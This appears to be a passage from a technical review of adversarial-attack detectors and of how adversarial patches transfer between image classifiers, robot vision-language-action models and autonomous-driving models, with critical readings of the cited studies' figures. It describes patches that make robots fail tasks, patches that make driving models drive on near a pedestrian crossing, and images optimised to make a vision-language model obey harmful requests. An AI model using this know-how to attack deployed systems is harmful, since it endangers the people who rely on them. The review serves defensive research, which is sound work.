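The sharpest reversal between two detectors comes from a test on face photographs. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared five detectors on TIPIM, a gradient-based attack on face recognition, with ε = 4/255, and on three attacks that put a patterned object on the face. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked faces from clean ones.

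| Detector | TIPIM | Stickers | Glasses | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| LiBRe | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.999 |
| EPSAD | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| SPAD | 0.93 | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

LID, a detector based on distances to neighbouring points, does moderately well on TIPIM but is close to guessing on stickers and masks. LiBRe turns an existing network into a Bayesian one, which also estimates how uncertain its answers are. It almost never confuses a masked face with a clean one, but is close to guessing on TIPIM. These opposite results show that patches are not outliers by every detector's measure.

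LiBRe can detect some gradient-based attacks. On ImageNet photographs, with the same ε, it scored 0.95 on PGD, and LID scored 0.98. Both did much worse on TIPIM, so the faces or the particular attack must matter as well as the style. In their main text, Wang and colleagues don't name the attacks from which LID learned its layer weights for faces, and a different choice might have changed LID's results.

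Scale probably doesn't explain LID's failure on stickers, because a sticker is a strong perturbation. LID depends on ratios of distances, so a sticker could move the activations considerably and still escape detection if the distances to their new neighbours had an ordinary pattern. That would be a failure of direction in a broad sense, because the detector would be measuring a property that the sticker doesn't change.

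EPSAD, which uses an image-generating diffusion model, and SPAD, which learns from real faces that its builders have perturbed themselves, did well on all four attacks. So a detector can handle both styles, at least on faces. The best scores went to the detector that Wang and colleagues built, which never trains on a real attack image. They forge its training examples as follows:

1. Run FGSM on clean images, subtract the originals, and fit a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to the resulting perturbations.
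2. For each training batch i, alter the distribution at random: μ_i = μ + α_i · m_i and Σ_i = Σ + β_i · V_i. Here m_i and V_i are a random vector and a random matrix, and α_i and β_i are random sizes below a fixed limit.
3. Draw noise η from the altered distribution and erase most of it with a mask, x̂ = x + η · Mask(x).
4. Do this to half of the images in the batch, label them adversarial, and train an image network to tell them from the other half.

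The mask combines three maps of the image. The first marks the main object, the second marks the regions that most influence a classifier's answer, and the third marks edges, which a Sobel filter finds by responding to sharp changes in brightness. The mask limits the noise to edges that lie on the main object or in the influential regions.

The forged noise is a borderline case. Its distribution depends on a model, because FGSM used the model's gradient, but no individual sample is computed for the image it is added to. Many forged images probably wouldn't fool a classifier. The detector therefore learns what attack noise looks like, and it needs only the pixels, not the activations of the classifier it protects.

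Wang and colleagues model each attack's noise as a Gaussian cut off at ±ε and argue that all attacks under the same norm limit have similar noise distributions. The method forges distributions around that of FGSM, so in theory they should cover the other attacks too. On CIFAR-10, the choice of starting attack made little difference, and every combination of starting attack and test attack scored above 0.99. But the argument requires a limit on the size of each change, and pixels in a sticker or a mask may take any value. The theory therefore doesn't explain the near-perfect scores that the method achieved on stickers and masks in experiments.

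#### Removing the edge map

An ablation by Wang and colleagues gives the best evidence that location matters. They removed one component and measured the drop in performance on five attacks that use generative models to make their changes look natural. Such attacks tend to concentrate the changes in detailed and conspicuous areas.

| Attack | AUROC with the full mask | AUROC without the edge map |
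|---|---|---|
| CDA | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TTP | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| M3D | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Diff-Attack | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Diff-PGD | 0.92 | 0.55 |

Without the edge map, the forged noise fills whole regions, and the detector drops to about chance on the two diffusion-based attacks. CDA is the exception, and Wang and colleagues point out that its noise also covers more of the image. This pattern would fit a detector that was trained on dense noise and misses concentrated noise. Removing either of the other two maps lowered the scores by no more than 0.02, probably because they largely mark the same areas.

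The ablation changes more than the location of the noise. The edge map makes the noise sparse and also places it on edges, and telling which of these matters would require a comparison with noise at the same number of randomly chosen points. Removing the map also increases the total amount of noise in each training image, which may play a part. The ablation didn't include stickers, glasses or masks, so it doesn't show that the edge map is why the detector works on them.

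Among the same five attacks, EPSAD's AUROC was 0.97 on CDA, 0.47 on Diff-Attack and 0.15 on Diff-PGD. An AUROC of 0.15 means that EPSAD usually gave clean photographs higher scores than attacked ones. EPSAD and Diff-PGD both rely on diffusion models, which learn what natural images look like, so the attack may push an image towards what EPSAD's model scores as natural. Reversing EPSAD's scores would give an AUROC of 0.85 on Diff-PGD, but someone who doesn't know which attack to expect has no reason to reverse them.

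The face test contains no noisy but harmless photographs. A detector trained to recognise noise near edges might well flag a grainy picture from a cheap camera.

### Patches, flipped pixels and blur on CIFAR-10

Kaul and colleagues tested a wider range of perturbations, including several that don't use the model's gradient. In their main test, they attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and set the thresholds of the Mahalanobis and feature-squeezing detectors using only clean images. Accuracy counts both the altered images a detector flagged and the clean ones it let through.

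| Perturbation | Mahalanobis accuracy | Mahalanobis recall | Squeezing accuracy | Squeezing recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 91.3% | 95.3% | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Patch | 86.4% | 85.5% | 67.8% | 56.7% |
| C&W | 73.6% | 59.9% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| Universal perturbation | 66.4% | 45.6% | 53.7% | 28.5% |
| Five random pixels | 51.7% | 16.1% | 51.4% | 24.0% |
| Noise added to spatial frequencies | 49.9% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 21.1% |
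| Gaussian blur | 49.8% | 12.4% | 51.7% | 24.5% |
| Rotation by 8 degrees | 50.3% | 13.3% | 52.7% | 26.6% |

With equal numbers of clean and altered images, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean images passed. The table therefore implies that the Mahalanobis detector flagged about 12.7% of clean images and squeezing about 21%. Compared with these rates, the recall in the last four rows shows almost no ability to detect altered images. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 16.1% of images with five altered pixels, only slightly more than its rate for clean images.

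As with noise, whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the alterations changed the label. Five random pixels are about 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 image, and altering them will often not change the label.

The two detectors also differ on gradient-based attacks, since C&W is harder to detect than PGD with the Mahalanobis detector and easier with squeezing. C&W's small changes leave the activations closer to the clean ones but also make the wrong answer easy to undo by smoothing. A single ranking of attacks from "ordinary" to "outlier" therefore can't fit both detectors' results.

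#### The size of the patch

Patch size has a large effect that the patch row does not show. Kaul and colleagues used patches of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 pixels, which cover one sixteenth and one quarter of a CIFAR-10 image. They report results for the smaller patch separately, so the 86.4% in the main results is probably for the larger one.

| Perturbation | Mahalanobis recall | Squeezing recall |
|---|---|---|
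| Patch, 8 by 8 | 18.4% | 25.2% |
| Patch, probably 16 by 16 | 85.5% | 56.7% |
| Auto-PGD, ε = 4/255 | 49.3% | 83.9% |
| Auto-PGD, ε = 8/255 | 92.6% | 79.6% |

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. For the Mahalanobis detector, doubling its ε had much the same effect as enlarging the patch. This is what a failure of scale looks like, and it affects both styles. The detector is better at catching a large patch than a faint gradient-based attack, and better at catching the faint attack than a small patch. (Enlarging a patch also changes more positions and covers more of the object, so for patches one can't separate scale from location.)

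A stronger Auto-PGD attack was slightly harder to detect with squeezing. This fits the method, since an attack that goes further past the decision boundary is more likely to survive smoothing. A detector can therefore fail because a perturbation is too strong, not only because it is too weak.

Most ImageNet patches cover about 5% of the image, closer to the small patch here than to the large one, so the headline figure of 86.4% would be a poor guide to how well the Mahalanobis detector detects patches of that relative size.

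#### Training on FGSM and PGD

The test closest to this report's question is by Kaul and colleagues, who trained on FGSM and PGD images and tested on four other attacks. The "spatial" attack rotates the image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to 10% of the image.

| Detector | C&W | Square Attack | Spatial | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 71% | 88% | 86% | 91% |
| Feature squeezing | 90% | 94.5% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
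| Prime quantization | 97.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 95% |

The Mahalanobis detector did best on patches and worst on C&W, where it caught only 51% of the attacked images. If patches were the outlier, it should have done worst on them. The size of the perturbation explains this result more easily than its kind does, since C&W makes the smallest change it can, while the patches, if they were again the larger ones, replace a quarter of the image.

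Some caution is needed with the figures for squeezing. It caught 89% of patches in this test with a false positive rate of about 10%, but 56.7% in the main test with a false positive rate of about 21%. A different threshold can't explain this gap, because moving the threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other. The patches, the images or the smoothing must therefore have differed between the tests, and the same may be true for the Mahalanobis detector.

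Some of the paper's AUROC values are also inconsistent with its accuracies. For Square Attack, it reports an accuracy of 89.1% and an AUROC of 0.55 for the Mahalanobis detector, but that accuracy on balanced data requires an AUROC of at least 0.78. The large differences in the tables are probably real, but a gap of a few points between attacks means little.

#### Other images, other rankings

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the ranking was different again. The Mahalanobis detector was about 90% accurate on patches of either size, about 70% accurate on random pixel flips, and at chance on PGD. On CIFAR-10, it was most accurate on PGD, then patches, then pixel flips. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, it was near chance on all three.

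Kaul and colleagues attribute the low scores on both greyscale datasets to clean and attacked images having similar features in ResNet-18. That is plausible for PGD, but it can't be true of patches on Fashion-MNIST, because the same detector caught them nine times out of ten.

On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector flagged every image, clean or attacked, which gave it a recall of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. It did nearly the same with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. These scores mainly reflect a threshold that didn't suit the network or the data, so they aren't good evidence that the detector can't handle patches.

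#### Prime quantization

The paper's detector compares two descriptions of an image. The first is the classifier's activations for the image. To produce the second, the detector multiplies each pixel value by a power of ten, rounds it up or down to a neighbouring prime, and divides by the same power of ten. A secret list of random bits decides whether each pixel goes up or down. With a factor of 100, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

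The detector then finds the image's nearest neighbours in each description and measures how differently the two groups are arranged. It does the same with a few cluster centres from the training data. An attack should change the image's neighbours in the activations but leave them mostly the same in the rounded pixels. A small classifier uses six such measurements to decide whether the image has been attacked.

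In the main test, this detector was 97.8% accurate on PGD, 98.0% on patches, 97.0% on pixel flips and 85.7% on blur. It did worse on blur because blur distorts both descriptions in similar ways. When it was trained only on FGSM and PGD, it still flagged all the patched images, but also about one in ten clean images. So a supervised detector trained on small, spread-out perturbations can also detect patches if its measurements respond to both kinds of perturbation.

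It isn't clear why primes help. Using evenly spaced levels instead cuts accuracy on a mixture of gradient-based attacks from 94% to 62%. Yet with a factor of 10,000, rounding absorbs only changes up to 0.0018, less than half of one 8-bit colour level.

Kaul and colleagues also tested their own detector, but not the others, on Gaussian noise, which they treat as harmless. They report an accuracy of 96.4% and a recall of 96%, and conclude that noise doesn't trigger the detector. Recall is measured on images that the detector should flag, and the description of the test doesn't say which attack produced them. If those images were the noisy ones, a recall of 96% would mean that the detector flagged nearly all of them.

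Neither flipping five random pixels nor adding Gaussian noise depends on the model, but the researchers count it as a success both that the detector flags 96% of the pixel flips and that it passes the Gaussian noise. The different treatment might reflect a real difference between sparse and dense noise, or only a difference in how the researchers labelled the two.

### What a probe in a robot model learned

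A test with control patches shows that a detector can also respond to noise for reasons unrelated to attacks. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. They inserted patches into the camera images of simulated household tasks. One patch, made with an attack called UADA, was optimised to push the robot's movements away from the correct ones. The other was an unoptimised picture of a robot gripper.

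A patch depicting a gripper did more damage than the UADA patch. The success rate of the model π0.5 was 54.4% without a patch, 26.0% when the UADA patch appeared in ten short intervals, and 4.4% with the gripper patch. A patch can therefore be harmful because of what it depicts, and a detector that looks for signs of optimisation would find none in such a patch.

For each patch, Horiba and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell frames with the patch from frames without it. The probe averages the activations over all tokens at one layer, which gives a list h of 2,048 numbers, and computes

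p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This is almost the detector from the simple model above. The researchers then ran both probes on plain white, plain black and random-noise patches.

| Test patch | Flagged by the UADA probe | Flagged by the gripper probe |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's own training patch | 100% | 100% |
| White | 5.7% | 23.1% |
| Black | 2.2% | 16.3% |
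| Random noise | 100% | 19.7% |
| No patch (false positives) | 1.5% | 9.5% |

The UADA probe probably responds to something the UADA patch and random pixels have in common, such as dense, high-contrast texture. It flags every noise patch, so it hasn't learned to detect optimisation. Nor has it learned to detect obstruction, because it hardly reacts to white and black patches, which hide part of the scene just as the UADA patch does. The controls don't identify the shared property, and a patch with an ordinary busy pattern, like printed fabric, would be a useful further test.

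The gripper probe flags noise patches only about ten percentage points more often than empty frames. It responds about as strongly to white and black patches, which suggests that it responds slightly to any obstruction and much more strongly to the gripper itself. Whether a probe always catches noise patches or usually misses them therefore depends on what it was trained on. Noise moves the activations in a direction that the UADA probe uses but the gripper probe mostly doesn't.

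Scale and location are less likely explanations, because all the patches cover only part of the image and both probes average over all tokens. The UADA probe scores 100% on noise, which shows that noise patches can change the average enough for a linear probe to detect them.

The detection scores don't measure whether noise disturbs the robot, so they can't settle whether a probe ought to flag it.

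#### A feature that follows the patch

Horiba and colleagues also looked for a single internal feature that indicates whether the patch is present. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. For π0.5, 12 features could be active at a time. They trained it on recordings without a patch, then switched a patch on and off during ten tasks and computed the correlation between each feature's strength and the patch's presence. They chose the feature whose correlation exceeded 0.6 in the most tasks.

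Because the dictionary comes from clean recordings, it contains features the model already uses in normal operation. The patch strengthens one of these rather than adding a new one. An experiment on the robot's behaviour supports this reading. When the researchers weakened the feature only while the probe detected a patch, the success rate under the UADA attack rose from 26.0% to 32.4%. When they weakened it all the time with no patch present, success fell from 54.4% to 35.2%, which suggests that the feature does more than signal patches.

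As a control, they weakened randomly chosen features instead. Weakening some of these also raised the success rate, but by less, and weakening others lowered it. So correlation with the patch helped identify which feature to suppress, but it doesn't prove that the feature signals an attack. They used the white, black and noise patches to test only the probes, which use all 2,048 activations, so it is unknown whether this one feature also correlates with a noise patch.

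### High scores among related attacks

Two detectors published in 2025 have some of the highest cross-attack scores, but their tests included neither patches nor random noise. The attacks in these tests have much in common, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors would handle a different kind of perturbation.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP, a model for images and captions, to separate clean faces from attacked ones in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*. Their detector is supervised, because its training uses attacked images as well as clean ones, although they present it as modelling clean images. They trained on one attack at a time and tested on eight: FGSM, TIPIM and six variants of repeated or randomised gradient steps.

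The detector trained on FGSM was at least 98.4% accurate on every attack except TIPIM, where its accuracy was 94.5%. Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives clean and attacked images equal weight, dropped more on TIPIM, to 84.4%. Accuracy can stay high despite such a weakness when one group is much larger than the other.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between physical and digital perturbations. That can't be right, because TIPIM is a digital attack and they list it among the gradient-based ones. The strength of the attack is a better explanation. They tested ε values of 5/255 and 10/255, and in what appear to be the results for the larger value, the detector trained on FGSM reached a macro-F1 of 98.8% on TIPIM. The gap closes when the attack gets stronger, which suggests that the drop comes from the small size of the perturbations.

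Training on TIM, a variant meant to transfer better between models, gave a macro-F1 of 96.7% on TIPIM even in the first set of results. So the choice of training attack can matter within the gradient-based family too, and scale isn't the only factor.

*FeatureLens* takes a very different route and ignores neural activations altogether. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, describe each image with 51 numbers:

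- nine describe how its energy is divided among coarse and fine detail;
- 39 describe the strength and direction of changes in brightness;
- two describe edges and texture;
- one measures how far the image lies from a set of normal images.

A small standard classifier then decides whether the image is adversarial. The cross-attack test covered FGSM, PGD, C&W and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet photographs. Accuracy ranged from 86.2% to 99.6%, depending on the classifier and the pair of attacks.

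The lowest result was 86.2% accuracy on DAmageNet, from a small neural network trained on C&W. Its AUROC was 0.992, so its ranking was nearly perfect and the errors came from the threshold learned on C&W. A few labelled images from the new attack would have been enough to correct the threshold, but a user without them would have had to accept the errors.

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that clean and attacked images are linearly separable in these 51 numbers. It takes a clean image x and its attacked version x', writes φ for the list of numbers, and chooses the weights

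w = φ(x') − φ(x)

These weights separate the two images, and weights chosen this way would separate any two different points. But they depend on the pair. Another image, or another attack on the same image, could need quite different weights, and a detector has only one set. The proof therefore does not show whether a direction learned from one attack works for another, so a cross-style test is needed to find out.

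The test furthest from ordinary attacks used images optimised to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests.

| Limit on each pixel | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16/255 | 86.8% |
| 32/255 | 92.4% |
| 64/255 | 94.8% |
| None | 98.2% |

Accuracy rises with perturbation strength, as one would expect if scale limits the detector. In the last row, pixels may take any value, as in a patch, but the change isn't confined to a small region. It is also unclear how new the attack was to the detector, because Yang and colleagues describe the classifier as already trained but also split these images into training and test sets.

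Most of the 51 numbers summarise the whole image, so a patch's small area would limit its effect on them. If a patch covers 5% of an image and makes the changes in brightness there four times as strong, their average over the image rises by 15%. A faint perturbation that strengthened every change by 15% would raise the average by the same amount, so a detector that catches it by this average alone will also catch the patch. A patch only twice as strong as its surroundings would raise the average by 5% and might go undetected. Random noise over the whole image adds fine detail everywhere, so it could set off the same detector without changing any label.

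## Whether patches carry over to other models

An attacker usually can't compute gradients on the model inside somebody else's phone, car or robot. They can still make a patch using a model whose weights are public and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the real target.

### What counts as transfer

Transfer is measured by S_ij, the share of inputs on which a patch made on model i fools a different model j. If the attacker optimised the patch on several models at once, only success on models outside that group counts as transfer. An attacker who keeps querying the target while making the patch, as in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026), isn't relying on transfer.

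Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, divide this share by the patch's success on its own model:

transfer rate = S_ij / S_ii

The transfer rate includes errors that any patch would cause. Suppose a patch fools the model it was optimised on 75% of the time and another model 60% of the time, for a transfer rate of 0.8. If a noise patch of the same size fools the second model 55% of the time, the optimised pattern has added only five percentage points.

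Transfer is easy to confuse with other properties of a patch, which appear as separate parts of the objective that Pintor and colleagues used. They look for the pattern p that minimises

average over A of Σ_m Σ_j L_m(x_j with A(p) pasted in)

where L_m is model m's loss for the target label, x_j is a training image and A is a random rotation and shift. Summing over images makes the patch reusable, and averaging over A helps it survive printing and camera movement. Only the sum over models encourages transfer.

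A patch can carry over to other models but not to other images, or the reverse. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports patches that carried over better between models than between collections of images. Whether a detector recognises patches it wasn't trained on is a separate question, since a patch can be easy to recognise without fooling any model.

### Early tests

The best-known demonstration of an adversarial patch tests whether it works when printed, not whether it carries over to other models. Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. VGG16 was one of the five models on which they had optimised the sticker.

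"Adversarial Patch" tested transfer by optimising a patch on four of its five models and trying it on the fifth. For comparison, it also tested patches made on a single model and on all five, each against the models used to make it, as well as an ordinary photograph of a toaster. Each patch size was tested on 400 images, and the paper gave the success rates as curves, with no table of values. The optimised patches were far more effective than the photograph. Fooling an unseen model reliably took a much larger area than attacking a single image with full access to the model. The paper didn't test a patch made on one model against another, so the experiment can't show how much better a patch transfers when it is made on four models instead of one.

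The printed patch also had some effect on Demitasse, an image-recognition app from another developer, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

Pintor and colleagues later made it easy to repeat such tests by publishing ten ready-made patches. They optimised each one on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together, for a target label such as "banana" or "sock", and pasted it into 5,000 ImageNet photographs. These are some of their results:

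| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patched | Target label ranked first | Target label in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (used to make the patches) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 83.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 48.2% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 42.6% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| An adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
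| A network trained on far more images | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% | 12.5% |

On GoogLeNet, the target label ranked in the top ten for nearly half the images, compared with about 1% expected for an arbitrary label out of 1,000, but it came first for only 9%. The pattern therefore carries over, but usually too weakly to make the target label the top prediction. The adversarially trained network lost over 15 points of accuracy but almost never predicted the target label.

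### The same patches on ten classifiers

*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested these ten patches on ten classifiers, seven of which were not used to make them. The test used 5,000 images and was repeated with random noise added. "Targeted success" is the share of images that a classifier gives the patch's target label.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patch | Accuracy, patch and Gaussian noise | Targeted success, patch | Targeted success, patch and Gaussian noise |
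|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet* | 64.6% | 8.4% | 2.0% | 26.3% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-18* | 76.1% | 29.8% | 3.4% | 46.1% | 78.3% |
| SqueezeNet* | 66.6% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 58.0% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 19.7% | 7.0% | 27.7% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 78.1% | 51.6% | 6.9% | 4.5% | 30.7% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 46.5% | 6.9% | 11.7% | 39.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 76.5% | 47.4% | 15.1% | 10.9% | 31.7% |
| Xception | 74.9% | 38.9% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 16.1% |
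| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 68.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.7% | 83.7% | 67.0% | 0.7% | 8.9% |

*Used to make the patches.

Kumar and Agarwal cite ResNet-18's fall from 76.1% to 29.8% as an example of transfer, but ResNet-18 is one of the three networks the patches were optimised on. Those three lost 53 points on average, the five other convolutional networks lost 29, and the two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, lost about two.

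Most of the errors on unseen models were wrong labels other than the patch's target. ResNet-50 lost 21.9 points of accuracy but gave the target label on only 7.0% of images, so at least two thirds of the extra errors were other wrong labels. Some of these errors could come from the patch covering part of the object. The study did not test a noise patch in the same positions, which would have helped to separate the effect of covering the object from the effect of the patch's pattern.

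#### Patch and noise together

Adding noise to the patched images lowered accuracy much further. Besides Gaussian noise, Kumar and Agarwal used shot noise, which is stronger in bright areas, and impulse noise, a form of salt-and-pepper noise. Impulse noise lowered accuracy the most on nine of the ten classifiers, and cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 12.5%.

The paper presents the result as an interaction between patches and noise but doesn't report accuracy with noise alone. For ResNet-18, the missing number could change the conclusion. If Gaussian noise alone cut accuracy from 76.1% to 49.7%, the separate losses from patch and noise would add up to the observed drop to 3.4%. If noise alone cut it to 8.7%, the patch would remove the same share of correct answers with noise as without it. The dataset includes noisy images without patches, so this control would have been easy to run.

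The targeted success rates are better evidence that the patch and the noise work together. Noise alone should seldom make a network classify an image as "sock", yet adding Gaussian noise raised targeted success on ResNet-50 from 7.0% to 27.7%. A likely reason is that noise weakens the evidence for the correct label, so the patch has less to outweigh. But noise can also push many images towards a few labels, so even this result needs the missing control.

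The patches had a smaller effect on five object-detection networks. Their mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and naming objects, fell by 3.0 to 4.4 points with a patch and by another 12.7 to 17.5 points when noise was added. The first drop could be due to the patch blocking part of the image, and much of the second could be due to the noise alone.

#### Recognising an unfamiliar patch

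Kumar and Agarwal also trained detectors. They extracted image features with VGG16 or a vision transformer (ViT) and trained a simple classifier on them to separate clean images from images with one of the ten patches. They then tested it on new images with the same patch or one of the other nine. The table shows average accuracy for a classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent, on photographs from COCO and ImageNet.

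| Test | VGG16, COCO | VGG16, ImageNet | ViT, COCO | ViT, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same patch as in training | 98% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Same patch, noise added | 96% | 95% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Other patches | 71% | 69% | 80% | 77% |
| Other patches, noise added | Not reported | Not reported | 74% | 71% |

AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules, reached 99% accuracy on VGG16 features with the patch used in training, but it was among the classifiers whose accuracy fell most on other patches. Accuracy also depended on which patch was used for training. With VGG16 features, the average on the other nine patches ranged from 57% to 80%.

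An unseen patch here differs from the others mainly in its target label, because all ten come from the same procedure, have the same size and were optimised on the same three networks. A patch made by another method could be harder to recognise.

In their noise tests, Kumar and Agarwal added noise to both clean and patched images and still counted the noisy clean images as clean. The results therefore show that moderate noise does little to disrupt recognition of a familiar patch. They don't show whether the remaining errors are missed patches or false alarms, because the study reports only accuracy.

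Kumar and Agarwal also conclude that training with noise doesn't help, citing a drop in accuracy from 85.3% to 79.8%. But their usual detector also scores 85.3% on unseen patches without noise and 79.8% with it, so it is unclear what the training noise changed. Standard augmentations, such as random changes of colour and geometry, made little difference.

### Robots and driving models

In robot control, how well a patch carries over depends heavily on how the source and target models are related. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used OpenVLA, a public vision-language-action model, to make patches and measured how often other models completed tasks in LIBERO, a simulator of household jobs. They made one patch with simulated images and another with images from real robots.

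| Model attacked | Task success without a patch | With the patch from simulated images | With the patch from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| OpenVLA-oft-w, a fine-tuned relative | 98.3% | 5.8% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-oft, four separately tuned relatives | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0, a separately developed model | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The patches nearly disabled one relative of OpenVLA but had little effect on π0, which differs from OpenVLA in architecture, training data and how it produces movements. A noise patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 71.7%, almost as large a drop as the first patch caused on π0. The study didn't test a noise patch on π0, so that model's six-point loss is weak evidence of transfer. Lu and colleagues also tried a patch on a physical robot, in three tasks repeated three times, and it failed every time.

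Control patches can lower success rates much more than they did for Lu and colleagues. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a noise patch covering 5% of the image cut OpenVLA's success rate from 68.8% to 49.0%, and a plain grey one cut it to 48.2%. They placed patches at random, whereas Lu and colleagues chose positions that didn't hide objects, which probably explains most of the difference.

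Pang and colleagues optimised their patches on Prismatic-7B, the public vision-language model on which OpenVLA was built, without using any robot model. The patches still caused substantial losses in performance on robot models derived from Prismatic-7B. The effect was strongest in tasks that required locating an object precisely. It almost vanished when later training had greatly changed the inherited visual features, or when the robot model computed its movements through repeated small corrections.

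Fernandez and colleagues report that patches transferred much more evenly between three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In a driving simulator, they put patches on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and counted how often each model recommended driving on.

| Patch made on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
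| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| All three | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

The paper gives transfer rates of 0.73 to 0.91 and concludes that OmniDrive is partly protected because it uses a different image encoder, the part of the model that turns pixels into features. One of these rates is inconsistent with the paper's own formula. The LeapVAD patch succeeded 72.1% of the time on OmniDrive and 71.7% on LeapVAD, so the transfer rate should be 1.01, not 0.85. With this correction, OmniDrive has the highest average incoming transfer rate of the three models, and the rates no longer support the conclusion that it is partly protected. The results for a motorway scene have the same error.

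The matrices also include no results for noise or blank patches. Some of the success could come from how these models respond to any unusual poster in view, so the rates can't be attributed to the optimised pattern alone.

### Why some patches transfer

The most common explanation is that models learn similar features. Lu and colleagues turn this into a bound. Write z(x) for the source model's features and g(x) for the target's, and suppose that g(x) = z(x)A + e(x), where A is a fixed matrix and e(x) is whatever the matrix doesn't capture. If a patch moves the source features by Δz, the target features move by Δg, with

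‖Δg‖ ≥ σ · ‖Δz‖ − ε

Here σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction, and ε limits how much the remainder can change. If ‖Δz‖ is 10 and ε is 2, a σ of 0.5 guarantees movement of at least 3. With a σ of 0.1, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any movement.

Lu and colleagues found that a linear map explained about 65% of the variance in a target's features, but they don't report σ. In a space with thousands of dimensions, A may well flatten at least one direction almost completely. Moving the features a long way also needn't make the robot fail. Their tests with parts of the objective removed are stronger evidence. The full patch lowered OpenVLA-oft's success rate to 61.5%, compared with 85.8% without the terms that move the features. Removing only the term for the size of the movement gave 64.0%, and removing only the term for its direction gave 70.8%, so direction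 seems to matter more.

Similar architecture alone doesn't ensure transfer. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested patches for infrared images on four encoders related to CLIP. Two of them, OpenAI's CLIP and Meta-CLIP, have the same basic design, ViT-L/14. Patches made on OpenAI's CLIP succeeded against it 94% to 100% of the time, but patches made on Meta-CLIP had average success rates of only 13% to 28% across the models they were used to attack.

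A patch may also carry over because of what it depicts. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-Hijack* that a robot model must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, so a patch that looks like an arm should mislead many models. Their patches, which also suppress the features of the real arm, caused an average failure rate of 63.7% on 12 models. A plain picture of an arm did better than several optimised attacks. Horiba and colleagues found much the same with a picture of a gripper.

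Lu and colleagues interpret the same resemblance in the opposite way. They noticed that patches optimised only to disturb a robot's movements often look like its gripper, and they regard this as overfitting to the source. Both views could be right in different settings. A picture of an arm should work on any model that controls a similar-looking robot, but there is no obvious reason for it to work on a robot with a different arm.

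Optimising a patch on several models at once is meant to favour features the models share, but there is little evidence of a large benefit. In the driving test, the patch optimised on all three models did about as well on each model as the patches optimised on each of the other two alone. On LeapVAD, it did slightly worse than the average of those two patches.

Patch size has a clearer effect. On OpenVLA-oft, Lu and colleagues measured task success of 79.8% with a patch covering 3% of the image, 61.5% at 5%, 39.0% at 7% and 20.8% at 10%. A larger patch has more pixels to optimise and hides more of the scene. Careful placement limits the effect of hiding the scene, but measuring that effect would require tests with noise patches of the same sizes.

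### Are transformers resistant?

Kumar and Agarwal attribute the small accuracy losses of ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny to global attention. That explanation fits ViT-B/16, but Swin-Tiny computes attention within local windows and lost even less accuracy.

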